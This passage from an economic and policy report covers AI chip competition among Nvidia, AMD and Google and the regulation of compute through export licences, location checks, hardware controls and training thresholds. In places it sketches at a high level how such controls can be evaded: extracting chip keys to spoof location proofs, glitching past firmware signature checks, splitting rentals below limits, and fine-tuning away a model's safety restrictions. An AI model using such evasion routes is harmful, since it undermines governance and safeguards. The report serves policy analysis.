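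The word "already" is also hard to defend. The letter of intent covered future data centres, and Nvidia warned in November 2025 that the letter might never lead to a final contract. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in a funding round at the same valuation as Amazon and SoftBank. If the other investors paid a fair price, so did Nvidia, and the discount was close to zero.

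Anthropic got a similar offer after it ordered TPUs. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. The timing fits the idea that Nvidia was responding to Google. But Nvidia also invests in cloud companies that buy few chips from anyone else, so an investment alone doesn't show that the customer was about to switch to another supplier.

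Nvidia's rivals also buy shares in their customers. Google invested early in Anthropic, agreeing to hold no more than 15% of the company and to have no voting rights. Amazon invested in OpenAI when OpenAI committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips. If Nvidia's investments count as discounts, these do too, and the gap between Nvidia's prices and its rivals' may not have narrowed.

### How a threat to switch can lower a price

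The 30% estimate is weak, but the idea behind it could still be right. In 1982, the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig described a *contestable market*, in which even a single seller has to keep its price low because another company could enter at any moment, undercut it and leave without losing money. AI chips don't meet that strict condition, since a new design can cost billions of dollars that its maker can't recover. But a customer with a good alternative can still bargain for a lower price without using the alternative.

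The switching condition from the earlier porting example also gives the highest hourly price a customer should accept from Nvidia:

R/f + S/H

As before, R is the rival chip's hourly cost, f is its speed relative to Nvidia's chip, S is the cost of porting, and H is the number of Nvidia chip-hours needed. The table uses the earlier example's invented prices of $2.00 an hour for Nvidia's chip and $1.40 for a rival that is 90% as fast.

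| Buyer | Cost of porting | Highest price worth paying Nvidia | Cut needed from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, 100,000 chips | $50 million | $1.61 | 19% |
| Small company, 64 chips | $450,000 | $2.36 | none |
| Small company, with AI agents doing the porting | $11,000 | $1.58 | 21% |

The laboratory can demand a 19% discount without porting any code. The small company can't, because Nvidia could raise the company's price to $2.36 before switching became worthwhile. If agents made porting nearly free, the small company would have as good an alternative as the laboratory, though Nvidia might not bother to negotiate over 64 chips.

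A threat to switch suppliers works only if the customer could carry it out and doing so would hurt the seller. OpenAI could run TPUs only if Google had enough of them and data centers to put them in, and Patel and colleagues considered electricity Google's main bottleneck in late 2025. While the shortage lasted, Nvidia could sell any chip OpenAI refused to someone else at full price. Nvidia's reason to make concessions was therefore mostly to protect sales in later years, because a laboratory that has rewritten its software for TPUs can leave much more easily next time, and other companies may copy it.

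OpenAI can now threaten to use Nvidia's rivals without bluffing. It and Oracle are among the companies that have adopted TPUs, according to a November 2026 report by The Information, relayed by Asianet Newsable, although industry executives still described TPUs as a secondary option alongside Nvidia's chips.

### AMD's discount in shares

AMD has given its customers a discount that is easier to recognise. In October 2025 it agreed to give OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. It gave Meta a warrant of the same size in February 2026. The shares become available in stages as the customer buys more chips and AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

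At that price, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion. Shan and colleagues estimate the full rebate at close to 105% of what OpenAI pays for the chips, which implies purchases of about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. If AMD's share price were lower, the same shares would cover much less of the chips' price.

| AMD's share price | Value of 160 million shares | Share of a $91 billion bill |
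|---|---|---|
| $200 | $32 billion | 35% |
| $400 | $64 billion | 70% |
| $600 | $96 billion | 105% |

The first two rows overstate the discount, because the customer wouldn't receive all 160 million shares unless AMD's share price reached $600. That target is plausible, however, as Asianet Newsable reported in mid-November 2026 that AMD's shares had gained 131% since the start of the year, which would put them at about $495.

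Shan and colleagues joke that AMD's warrant practically refunds OpenAI 105% of the price of its racks. OpenAI would get that much only if every condition is met, and even then it has to pay for the chips years before it can sell all the shares. It also has to pay for buildings and electricity, which the warrant doesn't discount. A careful buyer would therefore count on much less than 105%.

The discount also exposes OpenAI to AMD's share price. If AMD's racks turn out to be unreliable, the share price will probably fall, and OpenAI's rebate will shrink just when the chips it bought are worth less.

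AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the discount. The two warrants cover 320 million shares, and AMD has about 1.6 billion in existence, so exercising them in full would give OpenAI and Meta around a sixth of the company. AMD's share price nevertheless rose 24% on the day it announced the OpenAI agreement, because investors expected the order to bring in more business. In effect, the rise compensated shareholders in advance for part of the discount.

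AMD hands over shares for almost nothing, whereas Nvidia receives shares for its money. American accounting rules therefore require AMD to subtract the warrants' estimated value on the date it granted them from its revenue, so its reported revenue won't show how much the discount has grown since then.

AMD is too small to offer such warrants to every customer. If ten customers each received a warrant for 160 million shares, they could together own half of AMD. Warrants suit a chipmaker that needs a few famous customers to prove its product works, and they don't change the price ordinary buyers pay.

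### Nvidia's prices and profits since the deals

Nvidia's accounts show no sign of a price war. Its gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, when its rivals announced most of their large orders. Nvidia reported record revenue for the latest quarter, and the increase of $19.6 billion over the previous quarter was more than twice AMD's data-centre revenue.

Nvidia's new products also sold quickly. Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia claims that the largest cloud companies got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. These customers were still buying readily from Nvidia, regardless of what they had ordered from AMD and Google.

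Prices have also risen for customers with the most bargaining power. In August 2026, Mint reported that some of Nvidia's biggest customers were facing price increases on servers containing its chips, in many cases of more than 15%. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. A server's price also includes parts and assembly from other companies, so Nvidia may not have collected the whole increase.

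Memory costs explain part of the rise, and Nvidia expects them to reduce its margin. But Nvidia can earn more profit on each chip even if its percentage margin falls. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25, and its price then rises by 15%. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports a margin range for the next financial year with a midpoint of 72.5%. At that margin, the product's cost would be about $32, and Nvidia's gross profit would rise from $75 to $83. This example assumes that the 15% applies to everything Nvidia sells, which is unlikely, but it shows why the forecast fall in margin is poor evidence of competition.

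The accounts rule out a large general price cut, but they don't show whether prices would have risen even more without rivals. Limits on manufacturing would make such a cut unlikely, since Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, was still describing demand as "far exceeding supply" in November 2026.

### Who gets better terms

The concessions have gone to companies that can convincingly threaten to use rival chips and can sign a contract lasting several years. A seller with market power would prefer such selective concessions to a price cut for everyone. At constant volumes, a 10% cut for all of Nvidia's data-centre customers would have cost it about $10.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Its whole planned investment in Anthropic is about the same amount, and Nvidia would receive shares in return.

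Anthropic gets its largest saving from using other chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that renting Google's Ironwood chip costs Anthropic up to 30% less per hour than owning and running Nvidia's GB200, and 41% less than owning and running the GB300. A company without compiler engineers like Anthropic's might not get much of that saving, because Google reserves its best software tools for its own staff.

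Smaller buyers can benefit indirectly. They can rent AMD chips from a specialist cloud company such as TensorWave, whose chief operating officer, Piotr Tomasik, told The Information that persuading customers to consider AMD had been "like chewing glass" for the first two years. He said things turned around in 2025, after outside tests showed AMD's chips matching or beating Nvidia's on some benchmarks, though he has a commercial interest in promoting AMD. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI may also pay less for AI models if those companies pass on their savings.

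Supply can matter to these buyers as much as price. Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, and Kress, its finance chief, ran the company until the board reinstated him on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). While Huang was away, Daniel Svonava, who runs the inference company Superlinked, told The Information that he doubted a finance chief would spend enough to relieve the shortage. He said the news had persuaded him to move from experimenting with other chips to using them in earnest.

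Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Marketplace that the change of leadership could speed up Nvidia's loss of market share. Huang returned within days, which removed Svonava's stated reason. But a company that has already paid to port its software can't recover that money by dropping its second supplier, so some buyers may keep theirs anyway. One company's decision doesn't show whether many did this.

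### Nvidia's investments and acquisitions

Nvidia has used its profits to strengthen its position in finance, software and new kinds of chip. According to NDTV Profit, JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest calculates that Nvidia's long-term off-balance-sheet obligations rose from $214 billion to $422 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. Guarantees for land, power and buildings bring the total to $530 billion. Some of these obligations secure parts for Nvidia's own products rather than help customers.

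Critics call Nvidia's investments circular because it invests in companies that spend the money on its chips. Nvidia's finance team replied in November 2025 that these investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies raised most of their money elsewhere. Patel and colleagues also thought the criticism was misplaced. Nvidia's claim that the investments were small is less convincing now, because it has since spent more than half of its operating cash flow over three quarters on stakes and acquisitions.

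Nvidia's agreement with Groq addressed a possible weakness in inference, the market in which new chip companies saw their best opening. Groq's chips answer individual users quickly. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leading engineers, in a deal that Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* puts at $20 billion. By March 2026, Nvidia had announced a Groq processor as part of its own inference racks. Groq remained a separate company and the licence isn't exclusive, but Groq lost most of the people who designed its chips.

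This gives buyers a better product from Nvidia but one fewer strong alternative to it. But Jon Peddie Research counts 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Mint, and Cerebras's initial public offering in May 2026 raised a record amount for a chip company. High prices attract this investment, although most of these companies have yet to sell many chips.

Hugging Face runs the website from which developers download most open AI models, and it maintains widely used libraries for running them. Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026 for about $12.93 billion, with roughly $11.9 billion going to investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

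Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' chips and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it. This rules out blocking rival chips outright, but an owner could favour its own chips less visibly by choosing the default settings, deciding whose faults to fix first, or learning early which models are becoming popular on rival hardware. Small delays for rivals would add to Nvidia's existing advantage, because new models already tend to run well on its chips first. Nvidia would also have a reason to keep its promise, since developers could move to another site if Hugging Face became less useful to them.

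### Cloud companies and the allocation of scarce chips

Nvidia has invested in many of the specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Patel and colleagues list CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale, and claim that rivals' hardware is "off limits" in these companies' data centres. They attribute this to the companies' incentives and don't cite a contract or an order from Nvidia. A cloud company that bought TPUs might fear getting fewer of Nvidia's newest chips, even if nobody at Nvidia had threatened it.

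The claim is too sweeping for at least one company on the list, Crusoe, which announced in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD's chips. But the worry is older than the TPU deals. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that customers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to competitors. Huang said the same month that Nvidia did its best to allocate chips fairly. Nvidia has also said that it treats every customer as a priority, whether or not it owns a stake in them.

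Google has also got its chips into data centres by guaranteeing rent. The cloud company Fluidstack installs Google's TPUs for Anthropic in buildings that belong to former cryptocurrency miners and have large electricity supplies. Landlords were reluctant to rely on a young company, because a data-centre lease usually lasts more than 15 years and AI chips are useful for only four or five. Google therefore promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack couldn't. Patel and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee quickly became standard for specialist cloud companies, and Nvidia now offers guarantees too. A rival may need the finances to back such guarantees, as well as a good chip, to win business from Nvidia.

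A shortage of AI chips also lets Nvidia win orders for other products by offering extra chips instead of a lower price. Suppose a data centre operator needs network switches, and a competitor's cost $3 million less than Nvidia's. Nvidia offers to sell the operator 500 extra AI chips if it buys Nvidia's switches. If each extra chip is worth $10,000 more to the operator than its price, the offer is worth $5 million, and the operator buys the more expensive switches. The competitor has no scarce chips to offer, so it would have to cut its price by another $2 million to match Nvidia's offer.

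According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, American investigators have explored whether Nvidia did something like this by unfairly giving more chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. There can be good technical reasons for selling the products together. A rack of 72 chips works as one machine only if its links are fast and reliable, and a customer with parts from one supplier knows whom to call when the rack fails. The concern is whether customers who preferred another company's switches could still get Nvidia's chips.

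### Competition inquiries

The United States Department of Justice began examining Nvidia under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It has recently asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments, sales practices and possible pressure on customers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. They have also looked at the Groq agreement and at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on AI chips and supercomputers.

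The news site Semafor reported on 12 November 2026 that the antitrust investigation was aimed specifically at Nvidia, but NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* notes that Semafor's report didn't give the investigation's scope. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters. It has previously said that it wins on merit and that customers are free to choose what suits them. The Justice Department hasn't accused Nvidia of breaking competition law, and investigations like this often take years and end without a lawsuit.

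The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in 2024. It found that Nvidia probably had a dominant position in data-centre GPUs, but approved the deal without conditions because customers could use other companies' software. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review such a small purchase in court. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Commission was also asking customers and competitors whether Nvidia bundled its products. The Commission had not announced a formal case over bundling by the end of 2025.

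French officials searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing charges, but it had not announced any by the end of 2025.

China's market regulator has publicly gone further than any other. In 2020, it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not force them to buy the two companies' products together. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law and said it would investigate further. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

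The Chinese case is hard to separate from the trade dispute with the United States, whose export controls were limiting what Nvidia could supply. The regulator published its finding during trade talks between the two governments. That November, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, though its summary of the agreement didn't name Nvidia.

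## What the number of chip suppliers means for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through its chips and data centres. Governments that do this have a reason to want fewer chip suppliers, even though competition authorities usually want more, because a rule is easier to enforce on one supplier than on fifty. If interchangeable chips divided Nvidia's market among more suppliers, some of these rules might become weaker. Rules that apply to factories, cloud companies or AI developers instead of chip designers would hardly change.

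### Why computing power attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models.

Computing power is *detectable* because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building with a large electricity supply. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. It is *excludable* because a chip can be in only one place, so a government can keep it from a particular buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make another. It is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Its *supply chain is concentrated*, so a government can regulate nearly all AI chips through a few companies.

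Only the fourth property depends directly on the number of suppliers. A data center full of AMD's chips is as easy to find as one full of Nvidia's. Having more chip designers could make computing power harder to measure, though, because chips with the same rated speed can do different amounts of work.

According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties can help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets computing power and enforce rules. The 19 researchers disagree about which instruments would be desirable. They also warn that badly designed ones could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power.

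| Instrument | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | companies that make, ship or hold chips | get permission for certain destinations or users |
| Location check | chip designers and data-centre operators | show which country each chip is in |
| Built-in control | chip designers | add parts or code that record or limit a chip's work |
| Cloud customer check | companies that rent out chips | find out who is using them |
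| Training-compute threshold | AI developers | count the operations used in training and follow extra rules above a limit |

### Export licences and cloud customer checks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832.

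For years the controls had a large gap. Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them legally in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export, because the cloud company sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

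A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The test also covers companies elsewhere with a parent in one of those places.

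Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Only about 86 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, slightly more than one 72-chip rack, would reach the same total at their rated 8-bit speed of 17.5 petaflops. The 12-million-TPP limit doesn't rise as chips improve, so each faster generation will reach it with fewer chips.

Exporters must now obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns the companies renting its chips. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about any prohibited use, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips that are already installed, so an operator may need permission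 if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. But a Chinese company might rent slightly less than the limit from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of about 7,500 H100s. It would struggle to train one large model on them, but it could use them for inference, which doesn't require fast links between sites.

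A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. The exemption makes expanding in those countries easier for Amazon, Google and Microsoft than for local cloud companies, so the rule may concentrate ownership further.

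### Chips that are never sold

A rule that applies to chip sales can miss in-house chips. Google and Amazon designed the chips that made up 30% of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026, mostly for their own data centres. A government register of chip sales might record Broadcom's sale of a TPU to Google but nothing that happened afterwards. If Google dealt directly with the factory, there might be no sale of a finished chip to record.

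Export controls partly avoid this problem, because sending a chip abroad is an export even if its owner doesn't change. The new rule also covers how the owner later uses the chip. But a TPU that goes straight into Google's American data centres never needs an export licence. To learn how such chips are used, a government has to ask the data centre's owner or the AI developer.

Governments can also control chips that are never sold by regulating the factories that make them. Under the new rule, chip factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS considers the designer "approved" or "authorized". As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, designers based outside Taiwan and a list of mostly allied countries can't qualify as authorized. Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. This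 licensing requirement covers both in-house and merchant chips, but it also lets the government influence which new competitors can get chips made.

### American law in December 2026

The remote-access rule is in force, but its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but WilmerHale points out that the bill hasn't become law. A court could therefore find that BIS has exceeded its powers. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls.

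| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS remote-access rule | license chips that serve Chinese customers from data centres abroad | in force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | require a way to track exported chips | cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
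| Match Act | restrict allies' sales of chipmaking machines to China | cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | give BIS explicit power over remote access | passed the House, not the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | let cloud companies report suspected misuse | introduced in June |

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Cloud Security Act is milder because reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

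The three bills in the middle of the table are much closer to becoming law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained them in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose agreement was needed approved adding them to the final bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still had to vote on this one.

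The Commerce Department can currently loosen chip controls without asking Congress. It had allowed Nvidia to sell some Chinese customers the H200, one generation older than Blackwell, though Nvidia said in November that it had stopped. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in such decisions, making the controls harder for a future administration to relax.

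### Location checks

Smuggling limits what export licences can achieve. The Chip Security Act would therefore require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or monitor the owner's inventory. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government about credible signs that someone had diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

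The Act doesn't specify a method. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one that measures delay. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the round trip can't be longer than 1,200 kilometres, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China.

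A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay it. Regulators therefore need servers fairly near the chips. The proof of identity also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and someone who extracted that key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Every other designer would need equally secure keys, and someone would have to test each company's version. If one design had weak keys, people who wanted to hide chips would buy that one. Software that made chips interchangeable would increase this danger, because a buyer could switch to the least secure brand without giving up much performance.

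An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Days before the bill cleared its last committee, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, but the software tracks only Nvidia's chips.

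### Controls inside the chip

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware that would let an AI developer prove facts about its training without revealing the model or the data. A Guarantee Processor would monitor the accelerator and check its work against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure would reveal tampering or permanently disable the chip if someone tried to break in.

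Suppose two governments agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size. Each accelerator's Guarantee Processor could count its operations, and the processors could combine their counts for the whole cluster. An inspector would learn only whether the total was below the limit.

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add such controls. Building them into the accelerator would be the most secure but would require the designer's help. A separate part, such as a modified network card, could fit existing accelerators, but an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. Changing the firmware, a device's permanent low-level code, would be faster still. The new firmware would usually need the manufacturer's digital signature, and attackers can sometimes get past the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

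Built-in controls would also be slow to take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to add them to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. If designers started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034.

The number of designers matters more for this instrument than for any other. Chips designed by Nvidia and Google provided 88% of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026, so a government that persuaded those two companies could cover most new computing power. If 20 designers had equal shares, it would need to persuade 18 of them to reach the same coverage. Auditors would have to examine every design, and its successor a year or two later.

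More designers would also raise the cost per chip of adding a control. If developing and auditing the control cost $50 million per design, a company that sold 5 million chips would pay $10 for each, while one that sold 50,000 would pay $1,000. A rule requiring the control could therefore help Nvidia keep smaller rivals out of the market. A shared, openly published design for the control would reduce that cost, and regulators would have to check only how each company had connected it to its chip.

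### Training thresholds and the size of 10^25

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. These rules apply to AI developers, so they don't depend on there being few chip suppliers, although governments may need chip or cloud records to check what a developer reports.

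A developer can estimate the total computation a model will need before training begins. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the European threshold.

At 10^15 operations a second, one petaflop machine would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach 10^25.

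| Petaflop machines | Time if fully used | Time at 30% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 years | 1,056 years |
| 100 | 3.2 years | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 39 days |

Cheap single machines therefore don't by themselves put such training within most people's reach. Hotz's ten AMD cards, which together provide 1.23 petaflops, would need about 258 years even at full speed. Ten thousand such sets would take less than ten days at that speed, but the cards alone would cost about $100 million at his 2023 prices and draw 35.5 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

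BIS's remote-access limit looks less strict by this measure. A cluster with 12 million TPP has a peak speed of 1,500 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% of that speed, it could do 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in about 257 days. The limit would therefore slow a Chinese developer considerably but wouldn't stop one willing to wait that long from training a model above the threshold.

### How shorter numbers complicate counting

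Inspectors who know only how many chips ran, and for how long, can't reliably calculate a model's training compute. Suppose that 10,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at 30% of their peak speed. They do about 7.7 × 10^24 operations if they use 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the European threshold, but about 1.5 × 10^25 if they use 8-bit arithmetic, which is above it.

The developer's own estimate doesn't have this problem, because it counts operations of any length equally. But an 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one, so two models with the same total may not have had equally useful training. Many training runs also mix formats, using shorter numbers for most multiplications and longer ones where rounding errors would do more harm.

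TPP instead multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones, but each has twice as many bits, so its TPP is the same in both formats. This stops a chipmaker from changing a chip's rating just by advertising a different format. It also assumes that an 8-bit operation is worth half as much as a 16-bit one. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for its V3 model in 8-bit numbers with little loss of quality, which suggests that an 8-bit operation can be worth more than that.

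Regulators could require developers to report how many operations they used in each number format. That would help regulators compare models, but a single threshold would still need an agreed conversion rate between formats, and engineers keep finding ways to train with fewer bits.

### Which layer has to stay concentrated

Controls that deny someone computing power need a bottleneck that the buyer can't avoid, and chip design isn't a very good one. A government that could control only Nvidia would lose influence over any customer able to switch to AMD or Google. If it could control the manufacturing of leading-edge chips, it could restrict the supply of all three companies' chips.

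Akimitsu also measures concentration in cloud computing and AI models. Cloud computing has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal companies, and the use of leading AI models has an index of about 1,150. Lithography, by comparison, is at the maximum of 10,000. Cloud companies can therefore help governments learn who is using chips, but a customer turned away by one of them can try several others. A chip designer that loses access to both TSMC and ASML's machines has almost no alternatives.

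The number of manufacturers may matter less than which governments have authority over them. TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, so American competition law has little power over either. The United States instead claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. If Intel and Samsung took a large share of TSMC's business, manufacturing would be less concentrated, but both companies are in countries that generally cooperate with American export controls. One equally good factory in China would weaken those controls much more than that shift would.

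A market with many chip designers but one leading manufacturer could therefore give buyers more choice without making export licences much harder to enforce. TSMC could also double its output, which would help to lower prices, and still be a bottleneck. Jon Peddie Research counts 150 companies developing AI chips, and that number is a bigger problem for location checks and built-in controls, which have to work on each design.

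The drawback is that the supply of advanced chips would still depend on Taiwan. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake there could interrupt most of the world's supply, however many companies designed the chips. Regulators want manufacturing concentrated enough to control, while governments worried about security of supply are paying for factories elsewhere. A few factories in several allied countries would be a reasonable compromise.

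### A separate Chinese supply chain

Chips designed by Huawei provided only 3.2% of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026, but Huawei's supply chain matters more to regulators than that share suggests. Huawei can't openly order from TSMC, so it relies on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. ASML has never been allowed to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC prints fine features by exposing each wafer several times with older equipment, which is slower and tends to produce more faulty chips.

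Memory is another weakness. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chips, planned for 2026, would use memory of its own design. It rated the chips at one petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 17.5 for Nvidia's Rubin.

Huawei planned to make up for slow chips by linking as many as 8,192 of them. If such a system worked as announced and ran at 30% of its peak speed, it would do 10^25 operations in about 47 days. Slow chips therefore don't prevent China from training large models, though it needs more chips and electricity to do so. It is harder to tell how many such systems SMIC and Chinese memory makers can supply with chips.

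The United States claims authority over Ascend chips as well, because SMIC makes them with American tools. But it can't inspect them in Chinese data centres or make Huawei add a location check. Its remaining influence is mainly over the machines that make the chips. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies and then impose controls on the allies' companies. Congress has softened the bill, so companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Netherlands has a strong reason to resist.

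Export controls may also become less effective because they give Chinese companies a reason to replace American technology. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in 2025 on similar grounds, though Nvidia would profit from their removal. Defenders of the controls can reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022, and that a delay of several years is valuable even if the controls eventually stop working.

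Portable software would help Huawei too. If poor software holds Huawei's chips to half the speed they could reach, fixing it would double the work those chips do without SMIC making any more wafers. The United States can't easily keep such software from China if its developers publish the code. Hotz's proposal would therefore weaken export controls more by making Huawei's existing chips more useful than by bringing new American designers into the market.

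A Chinese supply chain could still be regulated, because it would also be concentrated and the Chinese government could control it closely. If the United States and China agreed on limits to AI training, each could enforce them on its own suppliers. Checking the other's compliance would be hard, since neither would trust the other's cloud companies or chip designers. Petrie and Aarne propose open, auditable hardware partly for this reason, and suggest retrofitted parts for countries that can't buy the newest Nvidia chips.

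### Many small machines

The third possibility is that millions of people and small companies own machines with a petaflop or more. Together the machines would have enough computing power to exceed any current threshold, but the connections between them would be slow. If they trained a model with 70 billion parameters and exchanged one 16-bit number per parameter after every update, each exchange would involve 140 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take about a quarter of a second over the 600 GB/s links between Nvidia's A100s, and about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. With 500,000 updates, the machines would spend almost 18 years sending data over the internet.

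Researchers can reduce this delay by exchanging data less often and compressing it. In 2024, Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion word fragments. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/170 of the European threshold. If such methods improve enough, regulators could no longer rely on finding large training runs by looking for large buildings.

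Small machines already matter for changing and running models that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning is a short period of extra training that alters a finished model's behaviour, and it can remove the model's safety restrictions. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million word fragments takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which a petaflop machine running at full capacity would finish in under 12 hours. Once a developer has published a capable model, a training threshold does not prevent people from fine-tuning it in this way.

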